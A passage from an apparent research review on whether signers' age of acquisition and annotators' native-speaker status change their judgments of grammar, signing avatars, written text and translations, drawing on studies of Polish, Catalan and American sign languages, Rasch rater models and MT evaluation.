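| American: sentences | 78% | 68% (began at 5–7) | 59% (began at 8–13) |
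| Polish: form of single signs | 86% | 72% (began at 4–8) | 53% (began at 9–13) |
| Polish: parts added to signs | 90% | 65% | 56% |
| Polish: sentences | 82% | 56% | 46% |
| Polish: all 58 items | 87% | 66% | 53% |

The late learners scored little better than chance, although they had used the language for 25 years on average. Tomaszewski and colleagues stress that all the participants used it every day and communicated successfully in many settings. The test mostly measured whether they noticed small departures from native usage, like the missing articles and verb endings that adult learners of English overlook. However, some of the errors in the Polish test change the meaning, and the sentence test had only 12 items.

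The late learners fell especially far behind the native signers on signs that combine a hand movement with a particular facial movement. They often didn't notice a wrong mouth or eye movement when the hands were correct. This could matter when annotators rate signing avatars, whose facial movements are hard to animate.

The late learners in Tomaszewski and colleagues' study of Polish Sign Language resemble the American group more than the British one. The researchers excluded three people who had learned it as a second language, and the remaining participants all described it as their first language and their Polish as weak or very weak. As in the American study, people who started after about age 8 did worse than those who started earlier. But the researchers did not test anyone's Polish, so they may have missed some second-language learners.

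Tomaszewski and colleagues also discuss studies with different results. They cite *Age of sign language acquisition has lifelong effect on syntactic preferences* (2021), a study of Austrian Sign Language, as finding no robust effect of starting age on grammaticality judgments for some of the sentence types in the American test, although its title refers to a lifelong effect on preferences. The study compared people who started signing by age 3 with people who started between 4 and 7. This range is much narrower than in the Polish study, so any effect would be harder to detect.

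In a 1995 experiment, Emmorey and colleagues asked people to watch for a particular sign in a sentence. Errors in agreement verbs disrupted native signers but not late learners, although the late learners could detect such errors when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In other experiments, which did not require anyone to work out what a sign meant, people who had started ASL in adolescence distinguished handshapes at least as well as native signers. Late learners may see the details of a sign well but have too little attention left for them when they are also trying to understand it.

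### Understanding takes longer

Wienholz and Lieberman (2025), in *Tracking effects of age of sign language acquisition and phonology*, measured how quickly signers understand simple ASL sentences. A camera tracked the eyes of 48 participants as they saw two pictures, then watched a sentence such as "In my bag, I have an apple and a key", and chose the picture that matched the last sign. Half had started ASL before age 5, most of them at birth, and half after age 5.

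The early group chose correctly 99.3% of the time and the late group 95.6%, which was not a reliable difference, but the late group took about 0.3 seconds longer to respond. The eye movements showed that this delay arose when the last sign resembled the earlier one, as with the ASL signs for "apple" and "key", which share a handshape and a movement. With such pairs, the early group's eyes settled on the right picture after 735 milliseconds and the late group's after 1,199. When the signs did not resemble each other, both groups turned to the right picture at about the same time.

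In earlier experiments, native signers who made mistakes in repeating a sentence tended to substitute a sign that preserved the meaning, while late learners more often substituted one that looked similar but meant something else. This suggests that late learners spend longer on the form of a sign before they reach its meaning, which would explain why a similar-looking sign just beforehand interferes.

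Wienholz and Lieberman's late group is not directly comparable with the Polish one. Its members started learning ASL at 16 on average, and half had 5.5 years' experience or less. More than half were hard of hearing rather than severely or profoundly deaf, so many may have had English as a first language. The experiment cannot separate the effects of starting late, having little practice and learning ASL as a second language.

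Brain responses also suggest that a late start affects some parts of language more than others. In *Age of acquisition effects differ across linguistic domains in sign language*, Malaia, Krebs and colleagues (2020) found evidence that later learners put more mental effort into processing sentence structure, but not into processing the meanings of individual signs.

Morford followed two deaf teenagers who were first exposed to ASL at 12 and 13, and their comprehension improved when they could watch sentences more slowly and more than once. Annotators of signed videos should therefore be able to replay them and slow them down. But the Polish participants' scores differed widely even though they had unlimited time to answer and could watch each item twice.

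### From birth or just early?

Most of these studies include no one who started signing after birth but before age 4 or 5. SIGN-HUB, a European research project, included such people when it tested comprehension in Italian, Catalan and French Sign Language, and Zorzi and colleagues summarise the results. About 45 deaf adults took part for each language, in three groups of 12 to 16: native signers, early learners (ages 1–5) and late learners (6–15). Nearly all had been signing for at least 15 years.

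The participants did not have to judge grammar. In three of the tests they matched a sentence or question to a picture, and in the fourth they said whether a sentence described a short film clip correctly. The four tests covered:

- questions such as "Who licks the cow?" and "Who does the cow lick?"
- role shift, in which the signer turns their body or head to quote somebody, so that "I" means the person quoted
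- directional verbs, another name for agreement verbs
- relative clauses such as "the lion that the dog licks".

| Test | Italian | Catalan | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Native signers did better than both other groups, even on easy questions | Not yet analysed | No reliable overall difference; questions about the object were especially hard for late learners |
| Role shift | Native signers did better than both other groups, with and without role shift | With role shift, native signers did poorly and the others very poorly; without it, all did well | Native signers did better than early learners throughout, and better than late learners only with role shift |
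| Directional verbs | Native signers did better when the sentence did not match the clip | Not yet analysed | Native signers did better whether or not the sentence matched |
| Relative clauses | Native signers did better than early learners on both kinds, and better than late learners on object relatives | Native signers did better than late learners on object relatives | Native signers did better than late learners on object relatives |

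Native signers had an advantage in at least part of nearly every test, often even over early learners, who had started between 1 and 5. Early learners never reliably outperformed late learners, and in French Sign Language, late learners did better than early learners on the sentences without role shift. Zorzi and colleagues conclude that signing from birth has an effect beyond that of starting early.

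Education complicates the comparison, because the typical Catalan native signer had been to university, while the typical early or late learner had stopped at middle school. Among hearing native speakers of English, less educated people did far worse on relative clauses, so schooling may explain some of the Catalan gap. In France the native signers had the least schooling of the three groups, and they still did better on role shift and directional verbs. The Italian groups had similar education, so their results are the most convincing.

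The lack of a difference between early and late learners is weaker evidence. The groups were so small that the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference, and Tomaszewski and colleagues did find one with groups of 20. The late groups may also have included people who had a spoken language first, as the British group probably did. Zorzi and colleagues asked participants how they used written language, but the answers were too inconsistent to use.

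The results also do not show why signing from birth helps. The reason may be timing, or it may be that children with signing parents see fluent signing all day, while those who start at preschool see less signing, often of poorer quality. As evidence for timing, Zorzi and colleagues cite a study of deaf children in Israel who were learning spoken Hebrew in similar hearing families. Only those who had received hearing aids before 18 months understood complex sentences well. The degree of hearing loss and the type of device made no significant difference. But children who received hearing aids earlier had also heard speech for more months, so this study does not fully separate timing from exposure either.

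### A Catalan sentence with two readings

Most of the gaps so far could mean that later learners know the same grammar as native signers but apply it less reliably. One result from the relative clause test in Catalan Sign Language suggests that they may sometimes follow different rules. *Asymmetries in relative clause comprehension in three European sign languages* (Hauser, Zorzi and colleagues, 2021) describes the test in detail.

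Participants saw a picture of a cow between two giraffes. One giraffe was licking the cow, and the cow was licking the other giraffe. Participants were asked to find "the giraffe that licks the cow" (a subject relative clause) or "the giraffe that the cow licks" (an object relative clause). All three groups found subject relatives easier. On object relatives, the early and late learners scored below chance.

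Someone who forgets the sentence or stops paying attention will guess and score near chance. Scoring below chance requires consistently choosing the wrong giraffe. Zorzi and colleagues conclude that these signers understood the object relatives as subject relatives, and that their grammar has no object relatives. Such a grammar would not be strange, since in a well-known survey of about fifty languages, all had subject relatives but some lacked object relatives.

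The order of the signs suggests another explanation. Catalan Sign Language normally uses subject-object-verb order. In the test, "the giraffe that the cow licks" was roughly "same giraffe cow lick", where "same" marks the relative clause. Apart from "same", this is also the normal order for "the giraffe licks the cow", so only the direction of the verb's movement shows that the cow does the licking. Signers who relied on word order instead of the verb's direction would choose the wrong giraffe every time, even if their grammar allowed object relatives.

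Hauser and colleagues obtained the test sentences from native signers and put "same" at the beginning because those signers preferred it there. It can also come at the end, and later learners might have done better with that version. Native signers and early learners also did not differ statistically significantly on these sentences, so the results do not divide the signers neatly into two groups with different grammars.

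Whichever explanation is right, the later learners' errors were systematic. If only a tenth of the annotators were native signers, a majority vote would probably make the wrong giraffe the gold label.

### When native signers write the answer key

The Catalan learners' interpretations counted as wrong because they differed from those of native signers. The other tests also use native signers as the standard, so some of the native advantage may come from how researchers built the tests.

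For the British test, a hearing linguist who signs fluently wrote 168 sentences in consultation with deaf native signers. Three native signers judged every sentence. The team removed sentences that any of the three rejected as unclear examples, and those on which they disagreed, leaving 156. It then dropped 36 at random to shorten the test. The three signers had agreed on every remaining sentence, so other native signers were likely to do well on the test. Nobody checked whether later learners also agreed on these sentences.

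After the test, the team also excluded one native signer whose accuracy was more than four standard deviations below the others' average, which raised the native group's score. It then removed 23 sentences that fewer than 66% of participants had judged correctly. This cut used everybody's answers, so it did not obviously favour native signers. But 18 of the 23 sentences were supposed to be ungrammatical, so more than a third of participants had accepted each of them. Some linguists think that word order in BSL has few strict rules and depends mainly on what is new or already known in the conversation. If so, some of the "errors" may have been acceptable BSL.

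Whether native signers or later learners score higher can depend on who wrote the answer key, even when neither group is better at judging sentences. Suppose each group follows its own rules perfectly, and the two sets of rules agree on 80 out of 100 sentences. If native signers write the key, they score 100% and later learners score 80%. The scores are reversed if later learners write it.

Polish native signers also decided which items in the Polish test were acceptable, though none of them then took it. But different rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap there. Suppose that the late learners had firm rules of their own and applied them as consistently as the native signers applied theirs, so that they followed them on 87% of items. If their rules contradicted the key on a share d of the items, their score would be

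0.87(1 − d) + 0.13d.

This would equal their actual score of 53% only if d were about 0.46, meaning that the two groups disagreed about nearly half the items. That seems too much for people who use the same language every day. It is more likely that the late learners had no firm view about many of the items.

Answer keys based on native signers' opinions of what is grammatical may exaggerate the native advantage, but they don't account for all of it, because late learners also had more difficulty on measures that don't rely on those opinions. When researchers compared repeated sentences with the originals, late learners had changed the meaning more often. Similar signs also slowed down Wienholz and Lieberman's late group, even on sentences that nearly everyone understood.

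To find out how much they exaggerate it, researchers could check whether later learners agree with one another on the items where they depart from the key. If their answers are split, they are probably unsure. If most give the same "wrong" answer, as they did with the Catalan giraffes, they may be following a rule that the key leaves out.

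## Do early and late signers rate machine-made signing differently?

A signing avatar is an animated figure that signs, for example to announce a delayed train on a station screen. People who rate one have no answer key, as they would for a grammar test, so they rely on their own impressions. They may react to its hands, its face, the smoothness of its movements or the look of the character. Rating an avatar therefore resembles annotation much more than spotting planted errors does.

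In *Attitudes Toward Signing Avatars Vary Depending on Hearing Status*, Quandt, Willis and colleagues (2022) asked 184 ASL users to rate three signers in an online survey. Participants also reported the age at which they first learned a sign language, so the results link age of acquisition directly to ratings of machine-made signing.

### One signer in three versions

All three versions came from the same woman, a native signer of ASL. One was an ordinary video of her signing. For the motion-capture avatar, cameras recorded her body, hand and face movements, and software transferred them to an animated character. For the computer-synthesized avatar, she described each sign in a written code for handshapes, positions and movements, and a program produced the animation.

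Participants rated each version on four measures, using a scale from 1 to 5. They first watched the signer produce a short phrase, such as "Nice to meet you", and rated how much they would trust her and how comfortable they would feel with her (attitude). Next they watched eight single signs, including "milk", "library" and "wedding", and rated how easy each was to understand (comprehension) and how natural it looked (naturalness). Finally, they rated whether the signer seemed fluent, with clear movements and suitable facial expressions (impression).

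The table shows the average ratings and, in brackets, their correlations with age of acquisition. A positive correlation means people who started signing later tended to give higher ratings.

| Score | Human | Motion-capture avatar | Synthesized avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 4.40 (−0.08) | 3.02 (0.17) | 2.65 (0.39) |
| Impression | 4.67 (−0.23) | 3.28 (0.03) | 2.33 (0.33) |
| Comprehension | 4.62 (−0.20) | 3.79 (0.07) | 2.62 (0.39) |
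| Naturalness | 4.62 (−0.13) | 3.46 (0.09) | 2.17 (0.35) |

Later learners rated the synthesized avatar higher on all four scores, and all four correlations were statistically significant. They rated the human slightly lower, but only the correlations with impression and comprehension were significant. For the motion-capture avatar, only the small correlation with attitude was significant. The largest correlation was 0.39, so age of acquisition accounts for at most about 15% of the variation in any of the ratings.

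### Leniency or weaker sensitivity?

Later learners rated the human lower and the synthesized avatar higher than early signers did, so their ratings were closer together. They seem to have distinguished less sharply between good and bad signing. Leniency alone would not explain this pattern, because a lenient rater would give all three signers higher marks.

The correlations between the ratings support this. People who found the synthesized avatar easier to understand tended to find the human harder to understand (correlation −0.42), and impression and naturalness showed a similar pattern. If some participants had simply rated more generously than others, these correlations would have been positive. Later learners expected to enjoy avatars a little more (correlation 0.19), but general goodwill towards avatars should have raised the motion-capture ratings about as much as the synthesized ones.

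An online survey that pays with a gift card may attract careless participants, whose random answers would also pull every signer's score towards the middle of the scale. These participants would distort the correlations only if they tended to report that they started signing late, which is possible but not obvious.

Quandt and colleagues suggest that the age at which people began signing had less effect on ratings of the motion-capture avatar because it moved like a native signer. On this view, early signers object more to unnatural movement than to animation itself. But the two avatars also looked different, so the survey cannot separate the effects of movement and appearance. The researchers propose a follow-up that varies each while holding the other constant.

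### From ratings to pairwise choices

The survey's averages and correlations allow a rough estimate of how age of acquisition would affect choices between two signers. Participants started signing at about 11 on average, with a standard deviation of about nine years, so the estimate compares someone who started at 2 with someone who started at 20.

In attitude ratings, the motion-capture avatar leads the synthesized one by 0.37 points on average. Ratings of the synthesized avatar have a standard deviation of 1.12, so signers who started nine years later rate it about 0.39 × 1.12 = 0.44 points higher on average. They rate the motion-capture avatar 0.17 × 1.01 = 0.17 points higher. The lead shrinks by 0.27 points, to about 0.1, for someone who started at 20, and grows to about 0.64 for someone who started at 2. Individual signers' leads vary around these averages with a standard deviation of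 about 0.9. Dividing each average lead by 0.9 and applying Φ, as with the grammar tests, gives the share of signers who would prefer the motion-capture avatar. The same steps give the other rows.

| Comparison | Lead, start at 2 | Lead, start at 20 | Share preferring the leader, start at 2 | Share preferring the leader, start at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human over synthesized avatar, attitude | 2.2 | 1.3 | 96% | 84% |
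| Motion-capture over synthesized avatar, comprehension | 1.6 | 0.8 | 94% | 78% |
| Motion-capture over synthesized avatar, attitude | 0.6 | 0.1 | 76% | 55% |

When one of the two signers being compared is far ahead, early and late signers mostly choose the same winner. When the two are close, late signers choose at close to chance. A majority vote among five people helps early signers much more. It would favour the motion-capture avatar about 91% of the time with five people who started signing at age 2, but only about 59% of the time with five who started at 20. These figures assume that ratings follow a normal curve, which fits the human signer poorly because those ratings bunch near the top of the scale. They also treat the survey's rank correlations as ordinary ones.

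The groups in the survey may not all have ranked the three signers in the same order. Quandt and colleagues report that the type of signer made a significant difference to ratings among deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing participants, but that does not establish the order within each group. The human's lead was probably large enough to rank first in every group, but the two avatars' attitude ratings were much closer together. Hard-of-hearing participants gave the three signers an average attitude rating of 3.65. They rated the human lower than the other groups did, and therefore below the overall average of 4.40, so their ratings of the two avatars must have averaged about 3.3 or more, compared with 2.8 for the whole sample. They also rated the synthesized avatar higher than the other groups did, so they may have liked the two avatars about equally.

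### Hearing status and other limits

The deaf participants started learning ASL at an average age of 5.7, the hard-of-hearing participants at 10.7 and the hearing participants at 17.2. A correlation with age of acquisition across the whole sample therefore partly reflects differences between deaf and hearing people. Quandt and colleagues calculated this correlation to separate age of acquisition from hearing status, but correlations within each group would have been a better test.

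The hard-of-hearing participants rated the synthesized avatar most favorably on attitude, impression and naturalness, although they had started ASL earlier than the hearing participants and rated their own ASL as equally fluent. If only starting age mattered, the hearing participants should have rated it most favorably. This suggests that something besides starting age affected the ratings, but the evidence is weak because there were only 34 hard-of-hearing participants and their backgrounds probably varied widely.

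Most of the ratings were of single signs, which have no sentence grammar or transitions between signs. Late learners fell far behind on grammar tests, so the groups' ratings might differ more on longer passages.

The avatars also date from 2019 and early 2020, and better animation could change the results in either direction. If early signers mainly dislike unnatural movement, the groups may converge as movement improves, as they nearly did for the motion-capture avatar. But developers will then be comparing systems closer in quality, and late signers' choices are noisiest when two systems are close.

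### Harsher raters who understood more

Kacorri, Huenerfauth and colleagues had earlier surveyed 62 deaf and hard-of-hearing signers around Rochester, New York, for *Demographic and Experiential Factors Influencing Acceptance of Sign Language Animation* (2015). In a longer 2017 article, *Regression Analysis of Demographic and Technology Experience Factors Influencing Acceptance*, they analysed the survey further and added an experiment with 57 other people. The survey included no hearing people, so it avoids the main weakness of the later study.

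Each survey participant watched three synthesized avatars tell short stories in ASL, answered factual questions about each story, and rated each avatar from 1 to 10 on grammar, clarity, naturalness and similar qualities. The researchers then used regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant.

Age of acquisition had no reliable effect on the ratings. In the model that used only background characteristics, starting about nine years later was associated with a rating 0.8 points lower, the opposite direction from the 2022 survey, but the margin of error included zero. This was a weak test, though, because 43 of the 62 participants had learned ASL before age 5. The model also controlled for ASL use at home and type of school, which may be part of how an early start affects judgments.

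People who used ASL at home rated the avatars about 1.5 points lower, but the follow-up experiment did not confirm this difference. It did confirm that people who had attended schools for deaf children gave lower ratings than those who had attended mainstream schools. Yet the former students of deaf schools answered more of the factual questions correctly. Kacorri and colleagues suspect that this group was stricter because its members had used ASL more.

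This result matters for the 2022 survey, which measured comprehension by asking people how easy a sign was to understand. Later learners rated the synthesized avatar higher than early signers did, but that does not show they understood it better, because clarity ratings may reflect people's standards more than their understanding.

Participants' characteristics also explained more of the variation in the survey's scores than the choice of avatar and story did. The three avatars were similar in quality, and Kacorri and colleagues expect that the choice of avatar would have mattered more if quality had varied more. When developers compare similar systems by showing each to different people, a difference between the groups of raters could therefore look like a difference between the systems. Showing every system to the same people avoids this.

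### Realistic video and accurate signing

Newer systems can produce video that looks like a real person. In *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling*, Lakhal and Bowden (2025) compared their system with PENet and AnimateAnyone. Five people, whom they call "native BSL interpreters", watched six sequences in British Sign Language from each system and rated the accuracy of the signing and the realism of the video out of 10.

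| System | Accuracy | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Lakhal and Bowden's system | 5.47 | 4.07 |
| PENet | 3.57 | 1.73 |
| AnimateAnyone | 2.43 | 2.33 |

All five interpreters rated PENet as more accurate than AnimateAnyone, although AnimateAnyone had done better on three automatic measures of image quality. Lakhal and Bowden conclude that what appeals to non-signers does not match the accuracy of the signing. But they report no ratings by non-signers, so their evidence is that the interpreters' ratings differed from the automatic measures.

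The interpreters' ratings are more informative. They rated AnimateAnyone as more realistic than PENet but less accurate, so they could judge the two qualities separately when asked about each. People who do not know BSL could judge only realism, and would probably have preferred AnimateAnyone.

### Disagreement among deaf native signers

Learning to sign early does not guarantee that raters will agree. In *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation*, Jiang, Leong and colleagues (2025) hired 13 deaf native signers to rate translations from written German, French and Italian into the sign languages used in Switzerland. The translations were shown as moving skeletons so that a character's appearance could not influence the raters. The signers gave 11,471 ratings, using a slider from 0 to 100.

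Skeletons traced from videos of human signers averaged 77 points. A system that strings together signs from a dictionary averaged 22, and one that learned to generate the movements directly averaged 5. The dictionary system originally spelled out words missing from its dictionary letter by letter, which frustrated the evaluators. A second version left those words out and averaged 30, even though this loses information.

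To measure agreement, the researchers divided the scale into seven bands and calculated kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.36 between evaluators and 0.49 when the same evaluator rated a translation twice. Much of the disagreement between evaluators may therefore arise because each of them has trouble scoring the same translation consistently. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of clear criteria for a good translation into a sign language. This form of kappa is also strict, because it counts scores in neighbouring bands as complete disagreement.

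The evaluators agreed much better on the order of the translations. Their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.77 across all the systems, but a much lower one among translations from a single system. It was 0.22 for the system that averaged 5 points, where nearly every translation was bad and there was little to rank, and even the highest, for the second version of the dictionary system, was only 0.52. Native signers, too, agree much more about large differences in quality than about small ones, so a project that recruits only native signers should still expect noisy choices between similar outputs.

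### "Native", "professional" and "at least 10 years"

Researchers describe the people who judge generated signing in ways that are hard to compare. Kacorri and colleagues found this problem in older studies. Researchers in one study accepted people who signed daily, those in another asked participants whether they preferred signing or text, and those in a third had participants rate their own skill. In their 2015 survey, Kacorri and colleagues asked people when they had begun to learn ASL, and they urged other researchers to collect and report such details.

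More recent papers vary just as much in how they describe their evaluators. Jiang and colleagues give the most detail, stating that their evaluators were deaf and native and reporting the average number of years each group had been signing, which was usually the same as their age. Lakhal and Bowden do not define "native BSL interpreters", a term that could include hearing interpreters who grew up with deaf parents as well as deaf interpreters.

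Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SeRV*, had five "professional ASL signers" choose which of three avatars best conveyed an English text. They don't report the signers' hearing status or age of acquisition, so the group could include hearing interpreters who learned ASL at university. In a separate check, they asked hearing volunteers how well a reconstructed figure matched the signing in a video. People who don't know ASL can compare movements, but they may not know which small differences change the meaning.

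For *SignGPT*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 Deaf ASL users aged 20 to 30, each with at least 10 years of use. Someone who had signed from birth would qualify, but so would a 30-year-old who began at 20. Years of use are a poor substitute for age of acquisition, as the late learners of Polish Sign Language showed.

The missing information could matter more for systems that leave out the face. Wu and colleagues do not model facial expression. In *ROBOSTAR*, Zeng, Peng and colleagues (2026) transfer generated signing to a robot that cannot move its face or lips, and they acknowledge that this makes some signs harder to understand. If late learners of ASL overlook facial errors as the Polish late learners did, they would penalise such systems less than native signers would.

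Some of the published results would probably hold with different annotators. Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated the smoothness of their system's signing at 4.35 out of 5, compared with 1.26 for the competing system. With a gap that wide, early and late signers would probably agree on which system is smoother. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the winning avatar received 52 of the 100 choices, and the other two received 27 and 21. Another five signers could easily reverse the order of the bottom two.

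## Do native and non-native annotators disagree about written text?

Native speakers have labelled most of the standard datasets for language software, largely by custom. To find out whether learners could do this work, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*, gave both groups the same texts in English, Korean and Indonesian. They recruited 36 learners at three levels of proficiency, and three native speakers of each language. In each language they set four tasks of 120 items:

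- sentiment analysis: deciding whether a review is positive or negative
- natural language inference: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- named entity recognition: marking the names of people, places and so on
- reading comprehension: finding the answer to a question in a paragraph.

Half the learners could use a dictionary, and the other half saw a machine translation alongside the text. The native speakers scored 8.53 out of 10 on average, learners with dictionaries 7.72 and learners with translations 7.31. The learners also took longer, about 6.7 minutes for ten items compared with 4.1 for native speakers. Translations helped the learners of English more than dictionaries did, but dictionaries helped more for Korean and Indonesian.

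Majority voting brought the groups closer together. On average, the native speakers' majority answer was wrong on about 19 of the 120 items, and the learners' on 21.5. This comparison slightly favors the learners, because six of them voted on each item but only three native speakers did. With three learners voting, the average rises to about 22 errors for learners with dictionaries and 23 for those with translations. Both are still close to the native speakers' result, which suggests that many of the learners' mistakes were individual slips that the other votes corrected.

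Some of the remaining errors were probably mistakes in the answer key. The gold labels for natural language inference came from other native speakers, yet the majority answer of Yoo and colleagues' three native speakers differed from these labels on 35 of the 120 English items and 38 of the Korean ones. One item paired "People standing at street corner in France" with "Some people are taking a tour of the factory". Its gold label was "contradiction", but both learners and native speakers answered that neither sentence proves or rules out the other.

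### Where proficiency counted

The average scores out of 10 show how the gap varied with the task and the learners' level:

| Task | Basic learners | Intermediate learners | Advanced learners | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Inference | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Named entities | 8.0 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

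Each learner score comes from only six people, so small differences mean little, including the basic learners' apparent lead on inference. The clearer pattern is that basic learners tended to fail on harder texts, while intermediate and advanced learners were about equally accurate at every level of difficulty. Yoo and colleagues measured difficulty by features such as text length, vocabulary variety and the number of conjunctions. They conclude that an intermediate level is enough to annotate the sentences in typical datasets.

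Native speakers make mistakes too, so a disagreement between a native speaker and a learner may have nothing to do with language background. On sentiment, the native speakers were right 90% of the time and the advanced learners 84%. If everyone's mistakes were independent, two native speakers would disagree on about 18% of reviews, and a native speaker and an advanced learner on about 23%. Most of the mixed pair's disagreement would therefore occur even if both were native speakers.

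A few items separated the native speakers from the learners. One Indonesian question used a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by" and should be read as "religion". All the native speakers found the answer, but none of the learners did. In another item, a reviewer wrote in Korean that a film's story was difficult and that the film was worth watching, with no full stop in between. The native speakers took the review as positive and the learners took it as negative. Voting among the learners cannot correct mistakes like these, because they tend to make the same ones.

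Learners' good results on sentiment and named entities are weak evidence of how well they would judge style or idiom. A learner can correctly label the review "Film was boring and took too much long" as negative without noticing either mistake in it. Names are often easy to spot because they are capitalized or because the annotator knows the person or place. Both tasks depend on the parts of language that carry meaning, where experienced learners do nearly as well as native speakers. A dictionary also helps with these tasks by explaining unfamiliar words, but it helps much less with idiom. An annotator who looks up "travel" will find nothing wrong with light that "does its travel".

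Yoo and colleagues also simulated the effect of training models on learners' labels. These models performed about 94% as well as models trained on the gold labels. But the researchers generated the training labels from the overall pattern of learners' answers, so the simulation reproduced how often learners chose a wrong label, not which texts misled them. If learners consistently misread a particular construction, a model trained on their real labels could learn the same misreading.

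### How language testers separate strict examiners from weak essays

Marking essays and spoken answers is closer to quality rating. Examiners give scores on a scale, often for several criteria such as grammar and organisation, and have no answer key. Researchers in language testing have long compared native and non-native examiners, because an exam is unfair if the result depends on who marks it.

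A low score may mean that the essay is weak or that the examiner is strict. To tell these apart, researchers use the many-facet Rasch model, which Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, introduces in a guide for the Council of Europe. The "facets" are the things that can affect a score, such as the writer, the examiner, the task and the criterion. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies the model to people's and language models' ratings of summaries, it takes this form:

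log[P(score c + 1)/P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the text, ρ is the severity of the annotator, and δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion. The threshold τ is how hard it is to move from score c to the next score up, with a separate value for each step on the scale. The left side is the log odds that the annotator gives the higher of two neighbouring scores.

Suppose an essay has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. For an annotator with a severity of 0, the right side is 0.5. When this annotator gives the essay either a 3 or a 4, they give it a 4 about 62% of the time. For a stricter annotator with a severity of 1, the right side is −0.5, and the share falls to 38%. The essay is the same in both cases, so in the model, the difference comes from the annotators.

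To estimate how severe each annotator is, researchers need the annotators to mark some of the same texts. If one annotator marks only the first fifty essays and another only the last fifty, nobody can tell whether a difference in their averages comes from the annotators or the essays. With enough overlap, researchers can compare the average severity of native and non-native annotators. They can also add a term to the statistical model for a particular combination, such as non-native annotators marking grammar, to see whether a group is unusually strict on one criterion.

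The basic model assumes that all annotators distinguish good texts from bad ones equally sharply. Someone who gives nearly every essay a 3 may therefore come out as average in severity, although their scores contain little information. Researchers look for such people by checking how far their scores depart from what the model predicts. Even if a study finds that native and non-native examiners are equally severe, they may still differ in sensitivity, which is the main difference the grammar tests and avatar ratings found.

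Researchers can treat a language model as one more annotator. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva (2026) fitted a statistical model to hate speech ratings from nine language models and found that the language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. A project calibrating an LLM judge against native speakers could use the same method to see whether the judge is too lenient or disagrees with them about particular texts.

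### Do native examiners mark more strictly?

Native and non-native examiners seem to be about equally strict on average. In Bogorevich (2018), *Native and Nonnative Rater Cognition*, native and non-native teachers scored the same 12 recordings of people speaking English as a second language, and a Rasch analysis showed no difference in severity. When the teachers explained their decisions aloud, the two groups differed in how familiar they were with the accent and what they listened for.

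In *Native and Non-Native Raters of L2 Speaking Performance*, Bogorevich compared scores for 75 recordings, 25 each from speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Native and non-native examiners did not differ radically, but non-native examiners were more lenient towards speakers who shared their first language. This may be because a familiar accent is easier to follow. With text, an annotator might overlook a phrase that follows the pattern of their own language. A model that writes English with Chinese turns of phrase could then score better with Chinese-speaking annotators than with others.

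Eckes's *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* found that examiners of a German test for foreign learners differed strongly in severity, though each was fairly consistent. A project that hires a few native speakers to set its standard could therefore end up with a strict or lenient one by chance.

The two groups may also weigh criteria differently, and not always as the grammar tests would suggest. *Genre and Rater Variation in IELTS Writing Assessment* (Shoghi, Bahrami and Mahshanian, 2025) compared examiners whose first language was English with those whose first language was Persian. Both groups were consistent overall, but the native English speakers were stricter about the organisation of argumentative essays, and the native Persian speakers were more sensitive to grammatical accuracy in both genres tested.

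Later learners missed more errors in the grammar tests, but an examiner's score also depends on how much they think an error should count. Non-native examiners have usually studied English grammar as a set of rules, and many teach it, so they may penalise an error that a native speaker notices and forgives. Learners' essays also contain many obvious errors, so spotting subtle ones matters less.

Native speakers' scores can also reflect what they think of the writer. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026), Japanese raters assessed matching emails by native speakers and learners of Japanese. They scored the learners' emails lower on fluency, but also on status and solidarity, which roughly describe how competent and how likeable a writer seems. The gap in fluency was about twice the gap in the other two. Six LLM judges showed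 the same bias against learners, but all understated the gap in solidarity.

The study had no non-native raters, so it cannot show whether they would have been more lenient. But it suggests a risk in asking native speakers for one overall verdict, because unidiomatic wording may also lower their opinion of a reply's other qualities. The LLM judges' scores suggest that replacing the native speakers with a model would only partly solve this problem.

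### When professional translators replaced the crowd

Machine translation researchers have also found that the ranking of systems depends on who rates them, but their best-known comparison concerns raters' professional training. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) collected human ratings of translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. It covered ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English, some by machines and some by people.

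Crowd workers and professional translators scored each sentence from 0, for nonsense, to 6, for perfect meaning and grammar. Another group of professionals marked every error they found and classified it as major, minor or neutral. The penalty was usually 5 points for a major error and 1 point for a minor one. All these raters were native speakers of the language they were judging, so native status can't explain any difference between the crowd workers and the professionals.

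The rankings changed a good deal, as three of the translations show:

| Translation | Rank in WMT | Rank by crowd workers | Rank by professionals, scoring | Rank by professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased human translation into German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Second human translation into English | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP, a machine system, into English | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

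The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whichever method they used, but the crowd workers did not. The crowd workers judged the paraphrased translation more harshly, whose writers had deliberately departed from the original's wording. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

The crowd workers were more lenient than the professionals and less sensitive to differences between translations. Their average score was about 5 for each language pair, compared with about 4 from the professionals. Their scores for the ten German translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, a quarter of the spread in the professionals' scores, which ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The two groups differed this much even though they shared a native language and used the same scale.

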